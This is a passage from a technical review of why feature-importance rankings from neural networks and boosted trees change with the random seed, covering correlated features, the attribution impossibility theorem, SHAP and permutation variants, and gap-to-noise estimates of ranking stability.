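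Evidence for differences between whole networks comes from images. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, changing only the seed. For one design, the networks averaged 71.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, while averaging their predictions gave 76.9%. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that an object has several features, each enough to recognise it, and each network learns only some of them. Once those features classify the training images, little gradient remains for learning the others, so networks with different starting weights learn different features.

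Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this can happen in a two-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, when the data have a structure they call "multi-view". Whether natural images have that structure is an empirical question, and *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) treats it as a hypothesis. The result may not apply to tables, because when Allen-Zhu and Li used normally distributed inputs and labels from simple functions, averaging the networks did not seem to help. In one such case, a single network had an accuracy of 80.3% and the average had 79.6%.

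Despite that negative result, the networks may still have divided credit differently, because nearly interchangeable features can swap ranks with no visible effect on accuracy. In the linear example with $r = 0.98$, runs disagreed on the order of the features 43% of the time, but the error caused by the wrong division averaged less than 0.1% of the outcome's variance. Averaging the runs could not have improved accuracy by more than that.

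### The contrast with gradient boosting

Gradient boosting adds decision trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors of the trees before it, and never revises the earlier trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that the feature a model happens to use first therefore tends to stay ahead. Suppose the outcome is feature $A$ plus noise, and the first step fits part of $A$. At the next step, a feature $B$ whose correlation with $A$ is $r$ offers $r^2$ times as much improvement as $A$, or 81% as much when $r = 0.9$. If both features matter equally instead, linear boosting alternates between them, and the paper attributes the lasting lead to effects specific to trees, such as their thresholds and the random choice of columns. In its simulations with $r = 0.9$, importance within a group of five equally useful features became more concentrated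 as the number of trees grew. In the linear model trained by gradient descent, by contrast, more steps reduce an early lead. The paper leaves neural networks to future work.

### The impossibility argument

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues argue that correlation makes a satisfactory ranking impossible for any type of model. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. A ranking is

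- *faithful* to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$,
- *stable* if it is the same for all models,
- *complete* if it puts every pair of features in some order.

The theorem assumes that for two correlated features $j$ and $k$ there are models $f$ and $f'$ with

$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f').$$

A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. If it is also stable, it must put $j$ first for $f'$ too. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

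Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, and the deduction is correct. But their assumption only requires that the model class contain two models that rank the features in opposite orders, and neither model has to predict well. Any two features satisfy this assumption, whether or not they are correlated. For example, a linear model with weights 1 and 0 and another with weights 0 and 1 rank the features in opposite orders, even if one feature is pure noise. To support a conclusion about correlation, the assumption would have to require that both models predict well.

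For the linear example, we can calculate how good such models can be. Let $\Delta = w_1^* - w_2^*$ be the gap between the best weights. Among models that give the two features equal weight, the best one has a mean squared error that exceeds the minimum by

$$\frac{\Delta^2(1-r)}{2}.$$

Any larger tolerance allows models that reverse the order. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the required increase is 0.02 for uncorrelated features and 0.0004 for $r = 0.98$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and $r = 0.98$, it is 0.0064, which is 16 times as much because the increase is proportional to the square of the gap between the weights. A reversal therefore requires a smaller increase when the features are more correlated or their weights are closer.

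Caraker and colleagues also prove versions of the assumption that account for model quality. If swapping the two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, swapping their roles in any model gives another model with the same expected error and the opposite importance order. If the training algorithm also treats the features alike, each order has probability one half. MLP training usually does treat them alike, because the initial weights for all inputs are drawn from the same distribution.

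The probability of one half, however, is an average over new tables as well as new seeds. In a single table, two columns with symmetric roles still differ by chance, and the same one may rank higher with every seed. Least squares, for example, treats the two features alike and would rank each one higher in half of all tables, but it gives the same order every time it is fitted to the same table. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that changing only the seed will reverse the order of a pair.

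Caraker and colleagues make weaker claims about neural networks. Their impossibility result applies if training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant, but they do not prove that it does. They also suggest that very wide networks, like the linear model, have low curvature in the direction that exchanges two correlated features. They call this a conjecture because the necessary bounds are not available.

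In practice, how often runs disagree matters more than whether two opposing models exist. Any fixed order of a pair of features is unfaithful to at least a share $p$ of the runs, where $p$ is the misordering probability. In the linear example, always ranking the first feature higher would be wrong for 31% of the runs after 500 steps and almost none after 2,000. If $p$ is close to one half, reporting a tie gives up completeness but avoids an order that would be wrong for about half of the runs. Averaging importance over runs is one way to find such ties.

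### Correlated features with different importance

The formula for the linear model implies that two closely correlated features can keep their order if one matters much more than the other. Caraker and colleagues found such a pair when they trained 50 boosted-tree models (XGBoost) on the Wisconsin breast cancer data. The mean area of the cell nuclei and the mean number of concave points in their outlines have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order flipped 2% of the time. The largest perimeter and largest area have a correlation of 0.98 and similar average importance (0.940 and 0.901), and their order flipped 48% of the time.

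The two pairs differ in both correlation and importance, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the flips. In the same experiment, mean radius and mean perimeter have a correlation of 0.99, higher than the first pair's, but their order flipped only 28% of the time. In a separate table of 32,581 loans, applicants' age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86. Age was about three times as important, and Caraker and colleagues found no instability in the order of the two.

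Strong correlation isn't necessary for a flip either. In the German Credit data, two of five XGBoost models ranked an applicant's job type and telephone ownership in the opposite order from the other three. Caraker and colleagues used a threshold of only 0.3 for correlated features in this dataset, and they don't report the correlation of this pair. Five models are also too few to estimate the flip rate precisely. But the linear formula allows flips between weakly correlated features, because when the gap between two features is small enough, a small change can reverse their order at any correlation.

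Their simulations varied correlation and the difference between two features' effects separately. These also used XGBoost:

| $r$ | Equal effects | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

When the two features had equal effects, the flip rate was about one half at every correlation. As correlation rose, the effects had to differ more for the order to stay stable, as in the linear model. The exact thresholds are unreliable, though. In a second simulation in the same paper, with $r = 0.9$ and a difference of 0.2, the order never flipped, whereas the table gives a flip rate of 48% for those values. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

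In both the boosted-tree and MLP experiments on the breast cancer data, the training and test rows changed with the seed. The MLPs split 12 to 8 over whether perimeter or area was more important, nearly as evenly as the boosted trees did. But Caraker and colleagues report no MLP result for the pair with a correlation of 0.82. For neural networks, the claim that a large gap in importance keeps the order of correlated features stable across seeds is therefore supported mainly by the linear calculation and the analogy with boosted trees. The 20 trained MLPs could provide a first test, since their SHAP values already cover all 435 feature pairs.

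## How importance measures treat correlated features

Caraker and colleagues used SHAP to rank the breast cancer features. Another importance measure could order perimeter and area differently, even in the same trained network. Comparing measures on the same trained models would show how much the ranking depends on the measure.

### Three models that predict alike

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be near-copies with correlation $r = 0.98$, and let $x_3$ be independent of both. All three are standardised and normally distributed, and the outcome is

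$$y = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.6x_3 + \text{noise}.$$

Model A puts all the weight of the pair on the first near-copy, model B puts it all on the second, and model C splits it equally:

$$f_A = x_1 + 0.6x_3, \qquad f_B = x_2 + 0.6x_3, \qquad f_C = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.6x_3.$$

A and B each have a mean squared error only 0.01 higher than C's, which is small compared with the variance of the predictable part of the outcome, 1.35. Training only slowly changes how weight is divided among nearly identical features, so runs with different seeds can end close to any of the three.

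The table gives each model's ranking on a large sample, with the importance scores in brackets. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | $x_1$ (1), $x_3$ (0.6), $x_2$ (0) | $x_2$ (1), $x_3$ (0.6), $x_1$ (0) | $x_3$ (0.6), $x_1$ and $x_2$ (0.5 each) |
| Permutation importance | $x_1$ (1.98), $x_3$ (0.72), $x_2$ (0) | $x_2$ (1.98), $x_3$ (0.72), $x_1$ (0) | $x_3$ (0.72), $x_1$ and $x_2$ (0.50 each) |
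| Interventional SHAP | $x_1$ (0.80), $x_3$ (0.48), $x_2$ (0) | $x_2$ (0.80), $x_3$ (0.48), $x_1$ (0) | $x_3$ (0.48), $x_1$ and $x_2$ (0.40 each) |
| Conditional SHAP | $x_3$ (0.48), $x_1$ (0.42), $x_2$ (0.39) | $x_3$ (0.48), $x_2$ (0.42), $x_1$ (0.39) | $x_3$ (0.48), $x_1$ and $x_2$ (0.40 each) |
| Restricted permutation | $x_3$ (0.72), $x_1$ (0.04), $x_2$ (0) | $x_3$ (0.72), $x_2$ (0.04), $x_1$ (0) | $x_3$ (0.72), $x_1$ and $x_2$ (0.02 each) |
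| Leaving out and retraining | $x_3$ (0.35), $x_1$ and $x_2$ (0.00 each) | $x_3$ (0.35), $x_1$ and $x_2$ (0.00 each) | $x_3$ (0.36), $x_1$ and $x_2$ (0.01 each) |

The first three measures rank one near-copy first and the other last in A, and the reverse in B. The other three always rank $x_3$ first, although the near-copies together account for 0.99 of the total 1.35 and $x_3$ for 0.36.

### Permutation importance and extrapolation

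Shuffling $x_1$ breaks its link with $x_2$. The two features differ by more than 0.6 in 0.3% of the original rows and in 67% of rows after the shuffle. With real features, some of these combinations are impossible, such as retired children (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*) or pregnant men (Hooker and Mentch, 2019, *Please Stop Permuting Features*). The network has to extrapolate to such rows because the training data contained nothing like them.

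For a linear model this does no harm. Hooker and Mentch prove that the permutation importance of a feature in a least-squares model is on average twice its squared coefficient times its variance, whatever the correlations. A neural network is more flexible. Suppose a network has learned model C plus the term

$$\max(0,\ |x_1 - x_2| - 0.6),$$

which is zero for 99.7% of the original rows. The term adds only 0.00002 to the mean squared error. But it raises the permutation importance of each near-copy from 0.50 to 1.47, which moves both of them above $x_3$. Training has hardly any rows with which to correct a term like this, so it could differ from one seed to the next.

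Hooker and Mentch used simulated data to test the effect of extrapolation. The data had ten features with known coefficients, five of which were 1. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for networks with 20 hidden units. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked this pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The same error occurred with random forests but not with linear models. More training data reduced the error.

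In a second simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features. The predictions of 100 networks varied much more away from the data than near it. Hooker and Mentch argue that this variation raises permutation importance for networks, whereas random forests' predictions away from the data are systematically biased. The paper doesn't make clear whether all 100 networks had the same training rows, so some of the variation may come from differences in training data rather than starting weights.

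Borgonovo and colleagues propose a restricted permutation that keeps the new rows close to the data. It converts each column to a normal distribution by matching quantiles. It then predicts the column being permuted from the other columns, shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and reverses the conversion. If the converted columns are jointly normal, the new rows have the same distribution as the original rows.

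In the three-model example, this restriction prevents extrapolation and still gives an unused feature an importance of zero. But the score now covers only the information that a feature doesn't share with the others, which is very little for a near-copy. The near-copies also still change order, with $x_1$ ahead in model A and $x_2$ ahead in model B.

### Input gradients

An input gradient needs no artificial rows, so Hooker and Mentch say it avoids the extrapolation problem. But they point out that if a network's output changes sharply at a threshold far from any row, the gradient at every row can be small even though the feature has a large effect.

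Correlated features also make gradients hard to interpret. The gradient for $x_1$ measures the effect of changing $x_1$ while $x_2$ stays fixed, but near-copies rarely change separately, so the data determine the individual slopes poorly. Adding $x_1 - x_2$ to model C changes its slopes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.5 and −0.5, but raises the mean squared error by only 0.04. The data determine the sum of the slopes well, and it equals 1 in all three models and in the altered version of C.

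### Two ways of removing a feature in SHAP

SHAP relies on $v(S)$, the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. With $x_S$ for their values in this row and $X_{\bar S}$ for the other features, its two common versions are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Standard KernelSHAP uses the interventional version, which draws values for the unknown features from background rows, regardless of the known features' values. The conditional version draws them from their distribution given the known features' values in the row being explained.

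In model A, the contribution of $x_3$ is the same under both versions, so only the near-copies matter:

| Known features | $v_{\text{int}}$ | $v_{\text{cond}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | 0 | $0.98x_2$ |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Under the interventional version, $x_1$ gets all the credit. Under the conditional version, revealing $x_2$ first changes the expected prediction to $0.98x_2$, because $x_2$ nearly determines $x_1$, while revealing $x_2$ after $x_1$ changes nothing. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is the average of these two changes, $0.49x_2$, and $x_1$ gets $x_1 - 0.49x_2$. For a row where both features equal 1, $x_1$ gets 0.51 and $x_2$ gets 0.49, even though the model never uses $x_2$.

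The argument for interventional SHAP is that it describes the model. It gives exactly zero to a feature the network ignores, which is what an auditor would want when checking that a network doesn't use an applicant's sex. Conditional SHAP could give sex a large attribution just because the network uses other columns that predict it. That attribution may be a useful warning about indirect discrimination, but it isn't evidence that the network uses the sex column.

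The objection to interventional SHAP is that it relies on unrealistic rows. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues write in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) that filling in a feature from its own distribution makes sense only if the features are uncorrelated. Borgonovo and colleagues count SHAP among the methods that force a model to extrapolate. Interventional SHAP can therefore vary between seeds because the networks may divide weight differently among correlated features and may also extrapolate differently.

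El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Corr-SHAP*, favor the conditional version and propose a faster way to estimate it. Their method treats the features as jointly normal and, by default, replaces the unknown ones with their expected values given the known ones. For a nonlinear model, the prediction at the expected values generally differs from the expected prediction, so this default only approximates $v_{\text{cond}}$. The method also samples sets of highly correlated features less often and corrects for this by weighting.

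El Hamdi and colleagues tested Corr-SHAP on XGBoost tree ensembles, not on neural networks. In one simulated table, the label depended only on the sign of the first feature, and three other features were near-copies of the first, with correlations of about 0.99. Corr-SHAP spread the importance evenly over all four, whereas ordinary SHAP and permutation importance gave most of it to one of the first two. The researchers regard the even spread as correct because the four features share their information. But if the trees mainly used the first feature, which alone determined the label, the even spread describes them poorly. The researchers also call the attributions more stable, but they trained only one model per table, so they have no evidence about stability across seeds.

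### Leaving a feature out and retraining

Another approach is to delete a column, train a new model and measure how much the error rises. This avoids artificial rows, but each feature requires at least one more training run. Hooker and Mentch show that for a linear model with standardised features, the rise in error is approximately

$$\frac{\theta_k^2}{\mathrm{VIF}_k},$$

where $\theta_k$ is the coefficient of feature $k$ and $\mathrm{VIF}_k$ its variance inflation factor. In model C, each near-copy has a coefficient of 0.5 and a VIF of 25, which gives 0.01. If either one is missing, the new model uses the other instead. In the simulations by Hooker and Mentch, leaving features out also lowered the ranks of the two correlated features in neural networks.

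These scores change little with the seed, but they are misleading. A biologist who saw 0.01 for both near-copies might stop measuring both. That would raise the error by 0.99, almost three times as much as losing $x_3$ would.

The order of the near-copies is also unstable. Each score comes from a separate training run, and a neural network's error varies somewhat with the seed. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same expected score, which one ranks higher is random.

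Salih and colleagues describe one remedy, which repeatedly deletes the top feature, retrains the model, and reorders the list according to how the remaining features move. A feature can then rise once a feature that substitutes for it is removed. In their example of a boosted-tree model of airline passengers' satisfaction, ease of online booking rose from 15th place to fifth.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, by contrast, look for features that others make redundant. The Shapley value averages the improvements in prediction when a feature joins different sets of other features, while MinShap takes the smallest improvement. In their example, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ influences the outcome directly. The Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, so the first two features get credit even though they add nothing once $X_3$ is known. The smallest improvements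 are 0, 0 and 1.

MinShap selects features rather than ranking them, and near-copies cause the same problem for it as they do for measures that leave features out. In the three-model example, the smallest improvement from either near-copy is 0.01, so a selection threshold could exclude both. The smallest improvement would be zero for exact copies, although the method's assumptions rule out that case.

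Zheng and Raskutti also tested MinShap with small neural networks, on four kinds of simulated data with ten features. In three of them, the features that MinShap selected in different simulations had an average Jaccard index of 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.72 or 0.73 for leaving features out. In the fourth, where some features had an effect only when another feature had a particular sign, MinShap's index fell to 0.57. Leaving features out reached 0.94 there, but it selected many irrelevant features. These results compare different simulations, not different seeds on the same table, so they don't show how much either method would reduce seed instability.

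### Networks retrained on increasingly correlated data

Geoscientists have tested the effect of correlation on neural networks with simulated maps of sea-surface temperature. Each map had 460 ocean cells, which were the features of an MLP. The outcome was a sum of known nonlinear functions, one for each cell. They made nine versions of the data with increasingly strong correlations, and used four sample sizes from 1,000 to a million. For each combination of version and sample size, they trained ten networks that differed only in their starting weights, 360 in total.

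They computed attributions for the same maps in every network and calculated the correlation between the networks' attributions. Stronger correlation between cells did not lower the average agreement. With 1,000 training maps, agreement even rose at first, but it became much more uneven, so that some explanations matched closely and others poorly. With a million maps, the attributions agreed well at every level of correlation between cells. SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input gave similar results.

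Strengthening all the correlations also made the outcome easier to predict, so the rise in average agreement doesn't show that correlation makes explanations more stable in general. The benefit of more data may come partly from longer training, since a larger sample means more updates in each pass.

The experimenters also checked whether the disagreement came from SHAP or from the networks. They ran SHAP on square blocks of neighbouring cells and compared the results with the sums of the single-cell attributions. The two were almost identical, which they took as evidence that SHAP described the networks accurately and that the networks had learned different functions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the two calculations agree exactly for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, and the networks were learning a function of that form. Still, two other checks, which replaced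 cell values and compared the change in prediction with the attributions, also found no clear decline in SHAP's accuracy as correlation rose.

### Whether another measure can remove the instability

Conditional SHAP can make the scores more stable, because it uses only predictions on realistic rows, where equally good networks tend to agree. If the root-mean-square difference between two networks' predictions on such rows is $\delta$, then the global importance of any feature under exact conditional SHAP differs between the networks by at most $\delta$.

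To see why, let $h = f - g$. Shapley values are additive, so the difference between the two networks' attributions equals the attribution for $h$. That attribution is a weighted average of steps from $\mathbb{E}[h \mid X_S]$ to $\mathbb{E}[h \mid X_{S \cup \{k\}}]$. The mean square of a conditional expectation of $h$ can't exceed that of $h$ itself, so no step has a root mean square above $\delta$, and neither does their average.

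So two features can't change order if their importances in one network differ by more than $2\delta$. Interventional SHAP has no such guarantee. Models A and B have $\delta = 0.2$, but the interventional importance of $x_1$ is 0.80 in one and 0 in the other. Its conditional SHAP importances are 0.42 and 0.39.

The guarantee doesn't help with the order of the near-copies, because their scores are too close together. For a linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on two normally distributed features, the variances of the conditional attributions satisfy

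$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_1) - \mathrm{Var}(\phi_2) = (w_1^2 - w_2^2)(1 - r^2).$$

The feature with the larger absolute weight therefore ranks higher at every correlation below 1, as it does under interventional SHAP. For the two-feature linear model trained for 500 steps at $r = 0.98$, the flip rate would still be 0.43. This is compatible with Caraker and colleagues' conclusion that their impossibility result still applies to conditional SHAP if the correlated features have equal causal effects.

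So changing the importance measure can stop near-copies from jumping between first and last place, but it can't rank them reliably against each other. The new scores also no longer show which near-copy a particular network uses. The gain in stability would depend on how well one can estimate the conditional distributions, which is hard with many features and few rows. None of these studies compared interventional and conditional SHAP on neural networks retrained with different seeds, so the size of the gain on real tabular data is unknown.

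## Which positions in a ranking are least stable

Near-copies swap places easily because the gap between their scores is small relative to how much the scores vary between runs. This applies to any two features, correlated or not, so comparing the gap with the variation can show which positions in a ranking a new seed is most likely to change.

### The gap-to-noise ratio

Let $D$ be the importance of feature $j$ minus that of feature $k$ in one run, where $j$ has the higher average over many runs. The average of $D$ is the gap, $\Delta$, and its standard deviation is the noise, $\sigma$. A run misorders the pair when $D$ is negative. If $D$ is roughly normally distributed, the misordering probability is

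$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

The probability $p$ is 0.5 at a gap-to-noise ratio of 0, 0.16 at a ratio of 1 and 0.02 at a ratio of 2. The flip rate is $2p(1-p)$.

The noise here is that of the difference, not of either score. If the two scores have standard deviations $\sigma_j$ and $\sigma_k$ and a correlation of $c$ over runs, then

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_j^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 2c\,\sigma_j\sigma_k.$$

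If two scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.02, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.028$. If two nearly identical features instead share a fixed total importance, one score falls exactly as much as the other rises, so the correlation between the scores is $c = -1$ and $\sigma$ increases to 0.04.

Suppose six features have the average importances below, with independent noise of 0.02 each.

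| Feature | Average importance | Gap to the next | Gap-to-noise ratio | $p$ with the next | Average number of misordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.54 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.07 | 2.47 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| E | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| F | 0.04 | – | – | – | 0.28 |

The last column is the sum of $p$ over all five pairs that include the feature. E and F are the least stable pair, but E has the least stable position because it can change places with D above it and F below it, while F can only move up.

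The formula assumes that the difference in importance between two features is normally distributed across seeds. Caraker and colleagues use the same formula and bound its error with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which applies to averages of many independent values. A misordering probability concerns the difference in a single run, and for a single value their bound is at least 0.47, which is too large to be useful. Their test of 50 XGBoost models on the breast cancer data is better evidence, as it found no clear departure from normality in 412 of the 435 feature pairs. They warn that for neural networks, a few seeds with extreme importances could make the formula inaccurate.

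*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that holds for any distribution, $p \le (\sigma/\Delta)^2$. The paper considers repeated runs of a randomised explanation method, but the proof works equally well for training runs. Because the limit is so general, it is weak. It is 0.08 instead of 0.0002 for A and B, and 0.89 for D and E.

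### How well the formula fits trained models

Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with observed rankings for 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. The models were very probably all boosted trees (XGBoost), the paper's default model.

| Gap-to-noise ratio | Pairs | Observed misordering | Predicted misordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 674 | 0.180 | 0.401 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 0.229 | 0.227 |
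| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 0.151 | 0.127 |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 3 or more | 113 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The formula's predictions are close to the observed misordering when the ratio is 0.5 or higher. Below 0.5, where half of the pairs lie, it predicts more than twice the observed misordering. The paper calls this overestimate conservative but doesn't explain it.

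Ties are a likely cause. Suppose the trees use one feature in a tenth of the runs and never use the other. The difference in importance is then zero in 90% of runs and the same positive value in the rest, which gives a ratio of 0.33 and a predicted $p$ of 0.37. But the second feature never ranks above the first. In a survey of 77 datasets in the same paper, Caraker and colleagues counted how often each feature in a pair ranked strictly higher and took the smaller count, which would be zero for this pair. If they counted the same way here, such pairs would lower the observed average. MLPs rarely give a feature an importance of exactly zero, so the formula may overestimate $p$ by less for them.

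The gap, the noise and the observed misordering all come from the same models, so the comparison tests whether the normal distribution fits, not whether a few early runs can predict later ones. For neural networks, the paper reports only a correlation between a pair's ratio and its misordering. It was −0.87 among the 20 MLPs trained on the breast cancer data, close to XGBoost's −0.90. Some of this correlation is automatic, since the paper found −0.56 even when random numbers replaced the importances.

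### Why gaps shrink down the list

Because most tables have a long tail of weak features, the scores lie closer together further down. The exponential distribution is a simple model of this. If importances follow it with mean $m$, the gap between places $j$ and $j+1$ averages $m/j$. For 30 features and $m = 1$:

| Place | Average importance | Average gap to the next | Gap divided by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
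| 1 | 3.99 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.91 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 29 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Importance at tenth place is less than a third of its value at first place, and the gap to the next feature is only a tenth as large. Even if noise shrinks in proportion to importance, the gap shrinks more, so the top of the ranking is more stable than tenth place.

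Lower in the ranking, stability depends on how the noise varies across scores. If all scores have the same noise, the ratio keeps falling, so the bottom of the list is least stable. If noise is proportional to importance, the ratio is lowest around tenth place and then rises again (last column), so the middle is least stable.

In a linear model, seed noise shrinks much less than the gaps between features from the top of the ranking to the bottom. With standardised features, global SHAP importance is proportional to the absolute weight. Suppose the seed adds normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to every weight. The absolute weight of a strong feature then has standard deviation $s$. A useless feature has a true weight of zero, so its absolute weight averages $0.8s$ with a standard deviation of $0.6s$. The noise therefore falls by only 40% from the top of the ranking to the bottom, while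 the gap between the average importances of two useless features is zero. An MLP probably behaves similarly if its starting weights still influence the result. Tree ensembles can differ because they can leave a feature out entirely in every run.

*Modeling the variability of rankings* (Hall and Miller, 2010) gives a more general theory of how reliable the top few places are, for rankings in which noise obscures each item's true value. The highest and lowest values tend to be spaced out, while the others are bunched together. For distributions without very heavy tails, such as the normal and the exponential, the number of leading items in exactly the right order hardly depends on how many items there are. Adding weak features to a table should therefore have little effect on the top of the ranking. However, halving the noise increases the number of correctly placed leading items by only about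 40%.

The noise in this theory comes from limited data, and the conditions are strictest when errors are independent between items. One example ranks 2,000 genes by how well they separate tumours from normal tissue in 62 samples. The top four genes had much more stable ranks than the rest, and the 90% interval for a gene's rank spanned 1,400 places on average.

### Lists in which the middle moves most

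Lin and Wang trained 100 XGBoost models on credit-card data, and the feature rankings were stable at the top and bottom but unstable in the middle. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. Across the five columns with the best average ranks, the standard deviation of the rank rose steadily from 0.2 to 1.1 places. The six columns that took the most different ranks had average ranks between 24th and 37th out of 79, and one of them took 25 different ranks. Each of the five lowest columns kept the same rank in at least 81 models.

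Some of this pattern is arithmetic. A rank between 1 and $P$ that averages $\bar r$ over runs has a variance of at most

$$(\bar r - 1)(P - \bar r).$$

A feature whose average rank is close to either end of the list must have ranked near that end in most runs, which limits how much its rank can vary. The credit limit's average rank was 1.04, so the standard deviation of its rank could not have exceeded 1.8 places. For a feature with an average rank of 30, the maximum is 38 places.

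The stability at the bottom of the ranking is also not very informative. By default, XGBoost doesn't allow a split that isolates fewer than four customers, and the column that always came last applies to only two. Unless Lin and Wang changed this default, that column had an importance of exactly zero in every model, as did at least two other columns that apply to one customer each. The order of these columns probably reflects only how the sorting software handled ties.

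Such rare columns should also rank near the bottom by SHAP value in an MLP, since they affect so few rows. But training would hardly change their initial weights, so their order among themselves would depend on the seed. The bottom of the ranking can be noisy even in tree ensembles, as it was among the features with near-zero importance in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*.

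Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) conclude in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than those in between. They trained one neural network with two hidden layers to predict deaths among intensive-care patients and explained it with 100 different background samples, so the differences between rankings did not come from training. They then divided each ranking into quarters and compared the features in each quarter between samples. When each sample had 100 rows, the average Jaccard index was 0.90 for the top quarter, 0.79 and 0.83 for the middle two, and 0.95 for the bottom.

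The comparison by quarters supports this conclusion. The top and bottom quarters can exchange features across only one boundary, while each middle quarter can exchange them across two. If exchanges lower the index of both adjoining quarters by 0.10 at the first boundary, 0.12 at the second and 0.05 at the third, the values from the top quarter to the bottom should be 0.90, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.95, almost exactly what the study found. This result doesn't require the boundaries next to the middle quarters to be much less stable than the others.

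### Lists in which the leaders move

In *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect influenza in human lung cells from measurements of several kinds of molecules. Every update used all the training samples, so runs differed only in their starting weights and dropout. Even the leading features sometimes fell far down the ranking between runs.

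The eight molecules with the best average ranks, out of 351, were mostly near the top but sometimes dropped to the middle. The eight with the worst averages stayed mostly near the bottom. A few molecules usually ranked very low but occasionally very high, so a single run could have made one of them look important. Some of the plotted ranks come from versions of the data with added noise columns, which pushed the leading molecules down, but Claborne and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to the random parts of training.

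The table had only 60 samples, about 45 of them for training. A linear model with 351 features and 45 rows would have at least 306 directions along which training leaves the weights at their starting values. The networks also separated infected from uninfected samples perfectly in the held-out data, which suggests that many molecules carried enough information to tell them apart. If several molecules were almost equally important and the starting weights strongly influenced the ranking, even its top positions would be unstable. Lin and Wang had 30,000 customers for 79 columns, so both problems were much less likely.

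Claborne and colleagues also checked whether the rankings differed between runs only because molecules from the same biological pathway were swapped for one another. The top ten pathway terms also tended to differ between runs, so they concluded that the instability does not come only from such swaps. However, an infection changes many pathways at once, so molecules from different pathways could still be interchangeable as predictors.

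Correlation between leading features has a similar effect. Suppose A and B in the six-feature example are near-copies whose scores have a fixed total, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard deviation of their difference is then 0.16, which raises the probability of misordering them from 0.0002 to 0.27. Their order becomes less stable than that of E and F at the bottom. B would also fall below C in 20% of runs.

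Caraker and colleagues applied this to lending in a simulation with XGBoost. Their table had 10,000 loan applications and eight features, five of which were kinds of income with correlations of 0.7. Among the 6,602 refused applicants, 43% received more than one top reason for refusal across 25 models. The top reason most often switched between salary and bonus. The 43% figure depends heavily on the number of models, because it includes any applicant for whom even one model gives a different top reason. A 2.2% chance of a different reason in each model would produce the same figure if that chance were equal for every applicant.

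### Relative and absolute instability

Direct experimental evidence also supports the claim that weaker features are less stable, but it uses a relative measure of instability. Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, trained networks from five random starts on each of two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured a pixel's instability by the coefficient of variation of its importance over the five runs (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and its "signal strength" by that same mean. With input gradients as the importance measure, pixels with a weaker signal were less stable.

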